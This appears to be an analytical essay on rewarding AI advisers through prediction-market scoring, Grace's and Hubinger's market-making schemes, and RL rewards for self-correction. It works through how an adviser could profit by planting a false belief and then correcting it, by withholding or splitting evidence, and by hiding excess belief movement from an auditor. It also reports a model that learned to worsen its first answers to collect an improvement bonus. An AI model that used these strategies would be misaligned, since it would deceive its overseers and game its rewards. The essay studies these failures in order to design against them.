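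With fair coins, the forecast starts at 0.25. An honest trader earns 0.22 on average by going first and 0.35 by going second. *The Structure of Signals*, a 2012 paper on games with private information, explains that if bets are truthful, the second trader effectively sees both clues. But when clues overlap, being first to use one matters more than seeing both.

If Alice has tails, she knows the event is impossible. She can move the forecast to 0 and earn 0.29, or she can pretend to have heads by raising it to 0.5, which costs her 0.41. If Bob has heads and believes her, he will raise the forecast to 1. Alice can then move it to 0 at his expense, and the logarithmic rule puts no limit on how much she earns.

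Bob should therefore be suspicious. Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium in which Alice either bets honestly or bets as though she has heads. With fair coins, she bluffs one third of the time when she has tails. If Bob has heads and Alice appears to have heads, he raises the forecast only to 0.75. When Alice bluffs, there is a 50% chance that Bob has heads, in which case she can earn 1.39 by correcting the forecast. Her average gain from correcting is therefore 0.69. She loses 0.41 on the bluff, which leaves her with 0.29, the same as she would earn by betting honestly.

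Bob's suspicion therefore limits the bluffing but doesn't end it. In one game out of twelve, the market gives an impossible event a 75% chance until Alice corrects the forecast. Anyone who acts on the forecast before then could make a serious mistake, although the final forecast is always right.

Without a fixed last round, even the eventual correction is less certain. Chen and colleagues show that when unrelated clues jointly determine the outcome, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades. If everyone were due to be honest at some point, a trader could gain by bluffing then and trading again later.

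### Paying less for later trades

Dimitrov and Sami proposed charging for later trades to make them less attractive. Chen and colleagues analyse a version that multiplies gains and losses by a number below 1, which shrinks further as trading continues. The false move then counts in full, while the correction earns less. This resembles using a low γ in training, but the market reduces the payment itself, so the reduction affects even a trader who cares as much about later rewards as about earlier ones.

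In the coin game, suppose the market pays only half as much for Alice's second trade. If she had tails, she would bluff one time in fifteen instead of one time in three. Bob would have more reason to trust her, so her bluffs would be more convincing. If he had heads, he would raise the forecast to about 0.94.

Chen and colleagues show that, with this discount, the forecast approaches the one that uses everybody's information, even if trading never ends. The upper limit on the expected remaining error falls exponentially with the number of trades. But a trader who honestly learns something new late on also earns less for reporting it. An AI system under this rule would have less reason to plant an error, but also less reason to look for mistakes near the end of a project.

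### Whether manipulators attract correction

Some people are willing to lose money to move a forecast. Politicians, for example, have bet on themselves to make their chances look better. Supporters of prediction markets argue that such people attract better-informed traders, who profit by correcting the price.

In *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran laboratory markets in which some traders had an incentive to distort the price. The other traders allowed for this by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the manipulators did not make prices less accurate.

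*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a mathematical model of a manipulator whose target price is unknown to other traders. If traders expect the manipulator to favour a high price, they adjust for that on average, so the expected bias has no effect. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate, because it gives traders more opportunities to profit from research and so encourages them to do it.

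This argument is weaker when the manipulator plans to make the correction. In the model, the manipulator is willing to lose money, and those losses pay for other people's research. A manipulator who plans to correct the forecast wants to keep the reward for doing so and take money from anyone they have misled. Other traders will do the research only if they expect to finish before the manipulator reveals the truth.

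Laboratory results also differ. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that determined manipulators with enough money could mislead people who relied on the market's forecasts. Together with the 2006 study, which Porter co-wrote, this suggests that other traders don't protect a market's forecasts if they can't afford to oppose the manipulator.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how quickly real markets correct unjustified price changes. They ran the experiment on Manifold, a website where people bet with a currency that could be donated to charity at the time. For each of 817 markets, the researchers randomly chose whether to raise the forecast by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

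The trades initially created a 10-point gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. Other traders had narrowed the gap to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half of it remained after two months.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. Those with at least the median number of traders reversed 33% of the movement in a week, compared with 17% in the rest. An outside forecast also seemed to help. Markets whose question appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus reversed 47%, compared with 23% for other markets, though the evidence for this difference is weaker because only about 9% of the questions were on Metaculus. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so something else about the busier markets could explain their faster recovery.

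The markets were also small. On average, 27 people had traded in each, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which a 5-point move would cost more than about $2. Few people will spend hours researching a question to win so little. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 4-point moves in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, spending an average of about $16 on each. Prices again moved back towards their earlier levels, but a difference between the two groups was still visible on every day the researchers recorded.

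An earlier experiment gave a very different result. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, Colin Camerer made random bets on racehorses in a 1998 study and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within around 20 minutes. Races finish quickly and happen often, so bettors may agree more closely on what the odds should be. The bettors also saw the misleading bets cancelled, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi left their trades in place.

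The Manifold results are a concern for anyone relying on the forecasts, but they don't show that a manipulator would have made money. Rasooly and Rozzi never tried to profit from a correction. On average, other traders traded against the false moves, which is the unprofitable case in the earlier table. Under the logarithmic rule, a manipulator who lowered a forecast from 0.5 to 0.45, saw others restore a quarter of the difference, and then raised it to 0.9 would earn a total of 0.56 if the event happened. Moving it directly from 0.5 to 0.9 would earn 0.59.

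This calculation uses the average response, but a manipulator could look for markets where people tend to follow the manipulator's trades. Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest that repeated bets of different sizes, or persuasive comments, might move forecasts more effectively than one unexplained trade. Manipulators do attract correction on average, but it can be slow and incomplete, especially where there is little money to be made.

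Warning people about manipulation also has a drawback. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices. When manipulators were present, managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Suspicion led to worse decisions even without any manipulation.

### Several AI advisers and one forecast

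An overseer could let several AI advisers take turns changing the estimated probability that a piece of software will run for a month without a serious fault. Each adviser would see the current estimate and later receive the change in score it caused. This wouldn't require a literal market. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, a 2022 paper, shows that when traders base each change on all their information, a market scoring rule works essentially like a procedure in which agents announce their beliefs and update on one another's.

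If each adviser runs a separate, imperfect test of the whole program, their clues may overlap in the way that encourages them to report honestly at once. But if each inspects a different component and the program works only when every component does, the problem resembles the coin game. An adviser that finds a fault could first report that its component looks fine, wait for another adviser to raise the estimate, and then reveal the fault. The engineers might release the software in the meantime.

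Copies of one AI model may not fit either case, because they could share a blind spot that makes their test results agree for reasons unrelated to whether the software works. Chen and colleagues' results don't cover clues that are related to each other both before and after the outcome is known, so an overseer couldn't rely on the honesty guarantee.

Advisers that learn from one another can also make an error last longer. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated traders who adopted the market's forecast as their own belief to varying degrees. The more weight these traders gave the forecast, the less they corrected a false move, and when they adopted it completely, they corrected nothing. If other advisers left an error uncorrected in this way, the adviser that planted it could choose when to correct it. But to profit, it would also need others to move the estimate further from the truth.

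The simplest remedy is to give each adviser only one turn. An adviser who cannot correct the estimate later does best by reporting honestly the first time. A single turn works poorly if an adviser later discovers something important, so the overseer might allow further reports for less reward. The overseer could also collect all the reports before any adviser can read the others, then have a separate system combine them.

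Paying all the advisers according to their combined score would also remove the profit from misleading one another. In the earlier table, the manipulator's gain came entirely from the second trader's loss, and together they always earned 0.59. In the Jane Street comparison, by contrast, rewarding two copies together could make it worthwhile for one to lose points on a different score. A drawback of shared pay is that an adviser that does no useful work earns as much as the others.

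All of these payments depend on eventually learning what happened. The 2023 paper *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* proposes scoring each forecaster against a later one when there is no outcome to check. It proves that a forecaster earns the most by being honest if the later forecaster is honest and has enough information. With AI advisers, the overseer would have to make sure the later adviser had evidence the earlier ones could not have planted.

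## Paying an AI adviser for changing the overseer's mind

In Katja Grace's scheme, a buyer pays an untrusted expert each time the expert changes the buyer's mind. Unlike market scoring rules, the scheme doesn't need an outcome to check forecasts against.

In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, the expert can choose which evidence to show but can't fake it, because the buyer can check every item. The expert keeps showing evidence as long as changing the buyer's mind again would earn more money, so the buyer should end up with the conclusion that all the expert's evidence supports. That conclusion could still be false if the evidence is incomplete. For this to work, the payments must be worth more to the expert than keeping the buyer wrong.

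The buyer could cheat by reading everything and never admitting to a change of mind. Grace suggests tying the official verdict to an action. If the question is whether to follow a plan, the buyer commits to acting on the current verdict unless further evidence arrives before the period ends. If the question has no practical consequences, the buyer can commit to a bet instead.

### The order of the evidence

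Grace's argument covers only where the buyer ends up. Suppose an AI adviser has three genuine test results on whether a plan is safe. The overseer's belief is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Zero means even chances, a positive number means the overseer leans towards yes, and independent pieces of evidence add up.

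The overseer starts at log-odds of −0.5, a 38% chance that the plan is safe, so their verdict is no. The three results shift the log-odds by +1, −2 and +4.

| Order shown | Log-odds after each result | Chance that the plan is safe | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −2, +4 | 0.5, −1.5, 2.5 | 62%, 18%, 92% | 3 |
| +4, +1, −2 | 3.5, 4.5, 2.5 | 97%, 99%, 92% | 1 |

Of the six possible orders, the one in the top row earns the adviser three payments and the other five earn one each. An adviser using the most profitable order tells no lies and leaves the overseer with the right verdict. But after the second result, the overseer thinks the plan has only an 18% chance of being safe, which is further from the truth than their initial estimate.

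The incentive is worse when the overseer is already right. Suppose the adviser has only the two results that shift the log-odds by +1 and −2, so the log-odds end at −1.5 and the overseer's initial "no" is correct. If the adviser shows the −2 first, the verdict never changes and the adviser earns nothing. If it shows the +1 first, the verdict changes to "yes" and then back to "no", which earns two payments, so the adviser can make money only by first misleading the overseer.

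Grace's commitment limits the harm because the buyer doesn't act until the period ends. An engineer who applies an AI system's answer five minutes after asking doesn't have that protection.

### Splitting the evidence

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered Grace's scheme and eventually rejected it, according to *AI safety via market making*. He objected that an expert who plans ahead would split the evidence into arbitrarily small pieces to earn more.

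When the overseer pays for changes of verdict, the adviser needs to alternate between evidence for and against as well as split it. Dividing the +4 result into four equal parts still takes the overseer from no to yes only once. In the example, the favourable evidence adds up to 5 and the unfavourable evidence to 2. If the adviser could divide it freely, it could first show +0.6, which moves the log-odds to +0.1, and then show ten pairs of −0.2 and +0.2. Every piece would change the verdict, so the overseer would pay 21 times. If the first piece moved the log-odds only to +0.01 and the alternating pieces were a tenth of the size, the overseer would pay 201 times. Most evidence doesn't divide this neatly, but an adviser could report the results of 200 software tests one by one.

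The overseer could ignore small changes, for example by switching to yes only above 70% and back to no only below 30%. Each switch back to no would then require unfavourable evidence worth about 1.7. The adviser's unfavourable evidence is worth only 2 in total, so it could earn at most three payments, however finely it split the results. But it could still profit from moving the overseer back to no once and then to yes again.

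People may also give small pieces of evidence the wrong weight. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An adviser could present the case for one answer in many small pieces and the case against it all at once. A human overseer might reach the wrong answer even after seeing all the evidence, and Grace's argument doesn't allow for this.

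### Predicting where the human will end up

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal for training AI systems resembles Grace's scheme, but the adviser tries to move a prediction of the human's final belief instead of the belief itself. It uses two models, a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the human will eventually assign to "yes".
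2. The adversary writes a message to move that estimate as far as possible in either direction. It can query the predictor while deciding what to write.
3. The predictor reads the message and makes a new estimate. The two models repeat these steps until the estimates settle or they run out of rounds.
4. The human considers all the messages and gives a final probability.

In each round, the predictor's loss depends on how far its estimate was from the human's final probability. The adversary gets a larger reward the further its message moves the estimate. After training, the developers throw away the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions.

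The goal is an estimate that no further message would change. Hubinger explains this with a market in which traders can influence the event they are betting on. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents. A trader who can raise the event's probability to 90% can spend $60 on contracts worth $90 on average. A trader who can lower it to 30% can spend $60 on the opposite contract, at 40 cents each, and get back $105 on average. If the price stays at 60 cents while such traders are looking for opportunities, it probably already reflects everything they could do. Similarly, a stable estimate should reflect what the human would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments, including any the adversary hasn't made.

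This gives the scheme a defence that Grace's lacks. If the adversary always corrects the false beliefs it plants, a good predictor will learn that the human ends up believing the truth. Misleading messages will then no longer change the predictor's estimate, so they will no longer earn a reward. The adversary gains from planting a false belief only if the predictor hasn't learned this yet or can't predict whether the correction will come.

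A misleading message may never be corrected. A commenter on the post gives the example of a human who wants to know the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary claims to have picked two at random, 20 and 30, and concludes that the sum is about 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest, and the real sum is about 1,000. Hubinger replies that the adversary has no lasting reason to send such a message if another argument would undo its effect. The commenter points out that the correcting argument has to fit within the length of the conversation. Another reader worries that a message could persuade the human not to read later ones. Hubinger also accepts that people might find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones, in which case the estimate could settle on a wrong answer.

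### Why both models have to be myopic

An adversary that cared about its total reward could still release information slowly, as Christiano feared. Hubinger therefore requires it to care only about the reward for its current message, which he calls per-step myopia. It then has no reason to save a good argument for later and should present everything that supports its current direction at once.

Hubinger sees this requirement as more of an advantage than a flaw. He argues that nearly every similar proposal needs some form of myopia, and that per-step myopia should be easier to check than per-conversation myopia because an inspector would only have to find out whether a model plans ahead at all, not whether its plans extend into the next conversation.

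But a myopic adversary can still mislead and then correct without planning to. Suppose the right answer is yes and the predictor's estimate is 0.9. The estimate can rise by only 0.1 but could fall by 0.9, so the adversary looks for a convincing argument for no. If it finds one that lowers the estimate to 0.3, its most profitable next message may be the truth, which raises the estimate back to 0.9. It has then earned 1.2 in total without looking beyond the current message. So even with a myopic adversary, the predictor has to recognise that the human won't end up at 0.3.

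Hubinger suggests attaching to every message a copy of the adversary from the time it wrote the message. In later rounds, the adversary could question the copy, inspect its internal workings and expose any lie. Exposing a lie would move the predictor's estimate a long way and earn the adversary a large reward. Hubinger hopes the predictor will eventually learn that lies are always exposed, so that lies stop moving its estimates. Until then, an adversary that planned ahead could collect one reward for the lie and another for exposing it.

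The predictor has to be myopic because its estimates affect the rest of the conversation. The adversary chooses its messages in response to them, and those messages shape what the human ends up believing. A predictor that planned ahead might make a bad early estimate to steer the human towards an opinion that was easier to predict. It would then score well on all its later estimates, even if the human's opinion was wrong.

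### Whether silence pays

If the adversary always revealed everything, the predictor would learn to give the final answer immediately, and the adversary would then earn nothing. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that even a myopic adversary would do better by sometimes withholding information.

In the commenter's example, a human wants to know how many of a very large number of tossed coins landed heads. The human can check one coin per message and counts each unseen coin as half a head, so revealing a coin changes the human's total by half a head. If there are far more coins than messages, each reveal changes the predictor's estimate by almost as much. An adversary that reveals random coins can keep earning about 0.5 per message, and the predictor never gets to the true total.

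Hubinger called the withholding strategy "highly non-myopic". In his sense, a myopic adversary chooses the best message against the predictor as it currently is. An adversary that stays silent to influence what the predictor learns has a goal beyond the current message. The commenter asked how training could produce an adversary that ignores this influence. Hubinger said that rewarding each message separately would be a good start but wouldn't guarantee it, and that nobody knew whether his additional safeguards would work. The commenter expected this part of the proposal to fail.

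A simpler game with one coin supports the commenter. Suppose the coin landed heads, both models know this, and the adversary can send one message. The human thinks heads has a 50% chance unless the adversary reveals the coin. If the adversary has always revealed it, the predictor starts at 100%. Revealing the coin again would earn nothing, while staying silent would leave the human at 50% and earn 0.5. Silence is therefore the best choice against the current predictor, so Hubinger's definition of myopia doesn't rule it out. The game settles when the adversary reveals the coin half the time. The predictor then starts at 75%, and both choices earn 0.25.

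In this game, each extra round halves the predictor's initial error. With ten rounds, the predictor would start at 99.95%, so the withholding would hardly matter. But the error shrinks this way only because one message can reveal everything. In the commenter's example, which has far more coins than messages, the predictor could remain wrong.

### Judging each message at the end

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend market making to other kinds of decisions and show how paying for the immediate value of information can discourage corrections.

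In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. A seller has a persuasive claim that would raise this to 40%, and context that would then lower it to 20%. The buyer values information by how much they expect it to improve their logarithmic score, using their beliefs after seeing it. They would value the claim alone at 0.31 and the claim with its context at 0.04, so the seller earns more by leaving out the context.

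Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose waiting until all the information is in, then judging how much each piece improved the decision. If the buyer ends at 20%, they can see that the claim moved them too far. Judged by that final belief, the claim was worth −0.05 and the context was worth 0.09. The total is 0.04, the same as for presenting both together, so a seller who provides both can't gain by showing the misleading part first. These payments telescope like net-movement pay, but they use the buyer's final belief in place of the truth.

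This works only if somebody supplies the context. The scheme lets more copies of the AI model add information for as long as doing so is profitable, so one copy can earn a reward by correcting another. But a correct claim may be easy to challenge and hard to defend. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which an easily made argument wrongly refutes a useful claim, and answering that argument would cost 100. No copy makes the claim, because it would lose the dispute, so the buyer sticks with the worse decision.

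### How far a belief should move

The gain from splitting evidence depends on how the overseer measures movement in belief. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that if movement is measured as the squared change in belief, it equals the reduction in uncertainty, on average, for a Bayesian, a person who updates beliefs according to the rules of probability.

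Let b be the current probability of yes and b′ the probability after the next message. The movement is (b′ − b)². Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 at even chances and falls to zero at certainty. Subtracting the loss of uncertainty from the movement gives

(b′ − b)² − [b(1 − b) − b′(1 − b′)] = (2b − 1)(b − b′).

A Bayesian's next belief equals their current one on average, because if they expected to become more confident, they would already be more confident. The difference b − b′ therefore averages zero, and so does the right-hand side. So the expected squared movement equals the expected loss of uncertainty at every step, and adding up the steps gives the same result for a whole conversation.

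Suppose an overseer starts with a probability of 0.5 for a claim and ends up certain that it is true or false. Getting there in one step gives a squared movement of 0.25 and an absolute movement of 0.5. Now suppose the first message moves them to either 0.25 or 0.75, which gives a squared movement of 0.0625 and an absolute movement of 0.25. From 0.75, a Bayesian will go to 1 three times out of four and to 0 otherwise. This second step averages 0.1875 in squared movement and 0.375 in absolute movement, as does the second step from 0.25.

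| Route from 0.5 to certainty | Average squared movement | Average absolute movement |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| By way of 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Steps of 0.01 up or down | 0.25 | 25 |

If the overseer pays an adviser for how far each message moves the overseer's belief, the adviser can earn 50 times as much by releasing its evidence in tiny pieces as by releasing it all at once, though this would take 2,500 messages on average. Paying for the square of each movement removes that gain.

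Paying for squared movement doesn't remove the gain from planting a false belief, because the identity assumes that the overseer already allows for how the adviser chooses its messages. An overseer who wrongly trusts the adviser will move too far. Going straight from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a squared movement of 0.16, which equals the loss of uncertainty. Going down to 0.2 first gives 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. The detour therefore earns 3.6 times as much as the straight route, compared with 2.5 times under absolute movement, because squaring gives extra weight to large swings.

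### Excess movement as a warning sign

Squared movement may be more useful for auditing an adviser than for paying it. Without knowing any of the right answers, an auditor could record the overseer's belief after every message, add up the squared movements and subtract the total loss of uncertainty. The result should average zero for a Bayesian overseer who understands how the adviser behaves. In the detour above, it is 0.42.

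One conversation is rarely enough to show that an overseer's beliefs moved more than a Bayesian's would. Movement, the sum of squared changes in belief, averages 0.25 for a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and ends up certain. Because it can't be negative, it has at most a one-in-twenty chance of reaching 5. In a 2019 version of their article, Augenblick and Rabin prove that this cutoff can be lowered to 2.07, and their numerical work suggests about 1.31. An overseer who goes from 0.5 down to 0.2, up to 0.9 and then to 1 has moved only 0.59. If the adviser pushed them down to 0.2 and back up to 0.9 once more along the way, the total would be 1.57, which is below the proven cutoff.

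The auditor could instead average the excess over many conversations and test whether it differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this test only when the total movement is at least 3, because many tiny movements can produce false alarms.

But people's beliefs can also move too much when nobody is misleading them. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the loss of uncertainty justified. Overreacting to new evidence and giving too little weight to earlier beliefs both cause excess movement. Suppose movement and loss of uncertainty both average 0.16 in honest conversations, and an adviser misleads the overseer before correcting them in one conversation out of ten. Movement would then exceed the loss of uncertainty by about 26%, which is hard to distinguish from the forecasters' ordinary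 errors.

A better test would compare the same overseer's results with different advisers. Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, so each overseer may have a fairly stable baseline. Small errors in recording beliefs shouldn't matter much. In one of their simulations, errors that usually stayed within a 10-point range raised measured movement by about 2%.

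An adviser could also hide the excess. Leading the overseer from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps produces 0.04 of movement but reduces uncertainty by 0.16, a difference of −0.12. When conversations are averaged, four like this would more than cancel out one detour. An auditor should therefore look for too little movement as well as too much. The test also misses an adviser that leads the overseer straight to a wrong answer and never corrects it.

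### Experiments with language models

Holmes (2024) built a small working version of Hubinger's scheme in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*. Openly available language models could play both roles, but this version didn't include the reinforcement learning that would train them.

*From Competition to Coordination* tested the idea on a larger scale in 2025, again by prompting models instead of training them. In each trial, the same model played both the predictor, which gave a judgement, its reasoning and a probability, and the adversary, which wrote an argument to shift that probability as much as possible. The two roles alternated until the predictor had given ten judgements or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another.

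The researchers compared the accuracy of the predictor's first and last judgements for 16 models from three families. The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and moral intuitions and fairness (two parts of ETHICS). The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
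|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

Some mid-sized models improved much more. Qwen3 8B gained 11 to 18 points on every set of questions. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and most of the Llama family's gain on TruthfulQA came from a single model. The researchers also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. Part of the improvement over the first judgement might come from giving the predictor several more chances to reason about the question.

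The stopping rule may also end some conversations too early. Probabilities of 0.42, 0.58 and 0.46 are within 0.2 of one another, so they would count as settled even though the verdict changed twice.

None of these experiments tested a non-myopic adviser. The researchers instructed the adversary to shift the current prediction and did not reward it for its total effect over the conversation. They assumed that both models would act in good faith, and they list resistance to deceptive models as an open question. Comparing only the first and last judgements would also miss an adviser that misled the predictor in between and then corrected it.

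A direct test would be to train two groups of advisers on the same questions and evidence, one to maximize the reward for each message and the other to maximize the total reward for the conversation. If planning ahead makes the strategy more common, the second group should cause more excess movement and show misleading evidence earlier, even if the predictor's final answers are equally accurate with both groups.

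## Language models rewarded for correcting their own answers

The market-making experiments prompted language models without training them. Other researchers have trained language models with rewards for fixing their own mistakes. At least one of those models learned to make its first answers worse, an example of a problem that predates language models.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained program almost never reaches the goal by chance, so they added a smaller reward for riding towards it. In their first experiments, they did not penalize riding away. The program learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

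If a program earned one point for each metre of progress towards a distant goal and lost none for moving away, it could ride in a circle 60 metres across and earn about 60 points a lap for as long as it kept going. Rewarding a model only for improving its answers has the same flaw.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a general remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Each step then earns a bonus of

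γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

The agent now loses reward for moving away, but that penalty alone doesn't quite stop it from gaining by going in loops. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a loop takes the potential from 0 up to 10 and back to 0. If the bonus were simply the change in potential, the agent would earn 10 and then lose 10 one step later, when the loss counts for only 9, so each loop would earn 1. With γ in the formula, the first step earns 9 and the second loses 10, which again counts for only 9, so the loop earns nothing.

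Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(first state) remains. This total is the same for every route from a given starting state, so the best policy without the bonus is still best with it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other bonus for moving between states changes the best policy in some environment.

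The guarantee assumes that the agent doesn't choose its starting point. This assumption fails for a language model rewarded for improving on its own first answer, because the model writes that answer.

### SCoRe's bonus for a better second answer

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained two of Google's Gemini models, now several generations old, to answer each question twice. In their method, SCoRe, they told the model that its first answer might contain an error, without saying whether it did, and asked for a second one.

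Rewarding right answers was not enough to teach the models to correct themselves. They learned to write the best first answer they could and then leave it unchanged, which earned as much reward on the training questions as learning to correct mistakes.

Kumar and colleagues therefore added a bonus for improvement. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the first answer scores r₁ and the second scores r₂, the second earns a reward of r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), with α set to 10.

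| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

The bonus penalizes turning a right answer into a wrong one, so it rewards only the net change between the two answers. But it adds nothing for a right first answer. If a right first answer also earned 10, two right answers would earn 12 and a wrong one followed by a right one would still earn 11, so the model would have no reason to spoil the first. The strict form of Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy, which returns the potential to zero at the end, would also remove the extra reward for a right second answer, but SCoRe needed that reward.

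Whether the totals in the table matter depends on how much of the second reward training credits to the first answer. With discount factor γ, the first answer's share is

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂.

If the second answer will be right either way, r₂ is fixed and only the first term changes. A right first answer lowers the total when 1 − γα is negative, so spoiling it pays when

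γα > 1.

Kumar and colleagues do not state this condition, but it follows from their reward. With α at 10, any γ above 0.1 is enough.

| γ | α | Both right | First wrong, second right | Does spoiling pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 10 | 1.8 | 8.8 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | No |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | No |

SCoRe used the settings in the last row. The researchers report one test with a higher γ (the settings in the third row), in which the model again learned not to change its answers. That test provides little evidence about spoiling, because two right answers still earned more reward than spoiling the first.

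The model could gain by spoiling a right first answer even if it weren't sure of repairing it. After SCoRe training, the model kept about 98% of its right answers to mathematics problems right on the second attempt. With γ at 1, a right first answer would therefore earn an average total reward of about 1.74. A spoiled first answer would earn an average of 11 times the probability of repairing it, so spoiling would earn more if that probability were at least 16%. The model repaired 14.5% of its actual mistakes, but those were on problems it had failed to solve. It should find it easier to repair an error it had added to its answer to a problem it could solve.

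At γ = 0, comparing the second answer with the first has surprisingly little effect. By the time the model starts its second answer, r₁ is fixed, so subtracting 10r₁ can't change which second answer is best. The remaining term is 11r₂, so a flat reward of 11 for a right second answer would, on average, have pushed second answers in the same direction. The subtraction may still make training less noisy, but the flat reward would be safer if somebody later raised γ, because a right first answer would always add to the total.

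### Whether SCoRe's first answers suffered

SCoRe also protected first answers by penalising the model when they drifted from those of the original model. The first stage of training applied this penalty and rewarded only the second answer. The second stage relaxed the penalty, rewarded both answers and added the bonus.

The table shows accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems and on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems.

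| Test | Training | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Mathematics | SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Mathematics | Single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| HumanEval | None | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% |

The most useful comparison, with and without the bonus, shows no effect on first answers. Training on single answers did better on the first attempt by only nine problems out of 500. On HumanEval, first answers got worse by two problems out of 164, while second answers improved by 13. None of this looks like spoiling, and with a γ of 0 one would not expect any.

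### A bonus that did make first answers worse

Tang and colleagues trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart shown in a picture. The model then received the chart its code drew, or an error message if the code failed, and could revise the code.

In one set of experiments, they scored the whole conversation and used that single score to train both answers. For the first answer, this works like a γ of 1. The score was

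R₂ + wR₁ + 0.1 if R₂ is higher than R₁,

where R₁ and R₂ measure the quality of the two versions from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on the first. The table gives chart scores out of 100. "Shared" means that the researchers gave the model one first answer, which it had just written, and trained it only on different ways of revising it.

| Training | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
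|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, w = 0 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Bonus, w = 0 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Bonus, w = 0.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared first answer | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared, then both answers, no bonus | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

With the bonus and no weight on the first answer, the model's first programs became much worse. More than a third failed to run, compared with 8% without the bonus. The second version scored slightly higher than before, so someone who checked only the final charts would have missed the problem. Measures of self-correction would also have looked very good, because the model improved seven out of eight charts.

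Tang and colleagues say that giving the first answer half the weight of the second partly stabilised training. But the formula could still reward a model for making its first answer worse. The bonus for improving was 0.1 however small the improvement, and lowering the first score by d reduced the reward by only 0.5d, so any drop of less than 0.2 could increase the total. A model that scored 0.85 twice would receive 1.275, while one that scored 0.80 and then 0.85 would receive 1.35. The trained model doesn't seem to have found this strategy, since it improved only 2.2% of its charts and repeated its code more than half the time. Training can miss a strategy that would increase the reward, especially when repeating an answer is an easy way to get nearly as much.

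The researchers dropped the bonus from their final method. They first trained the model to revise shared first answers, then trained both answers together and rewarded only the second. In the first stage, training never adjusts the words in the first answer, so the model gains nothing by writing a poor one. This removes the incentive in the same way as setting γ to 0 does in SCoRe. When the researchers put the bonus and the half weight back into the second stage, the model repeated its first answer 81% of the time.

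### An exploit that its discoverers did not measure

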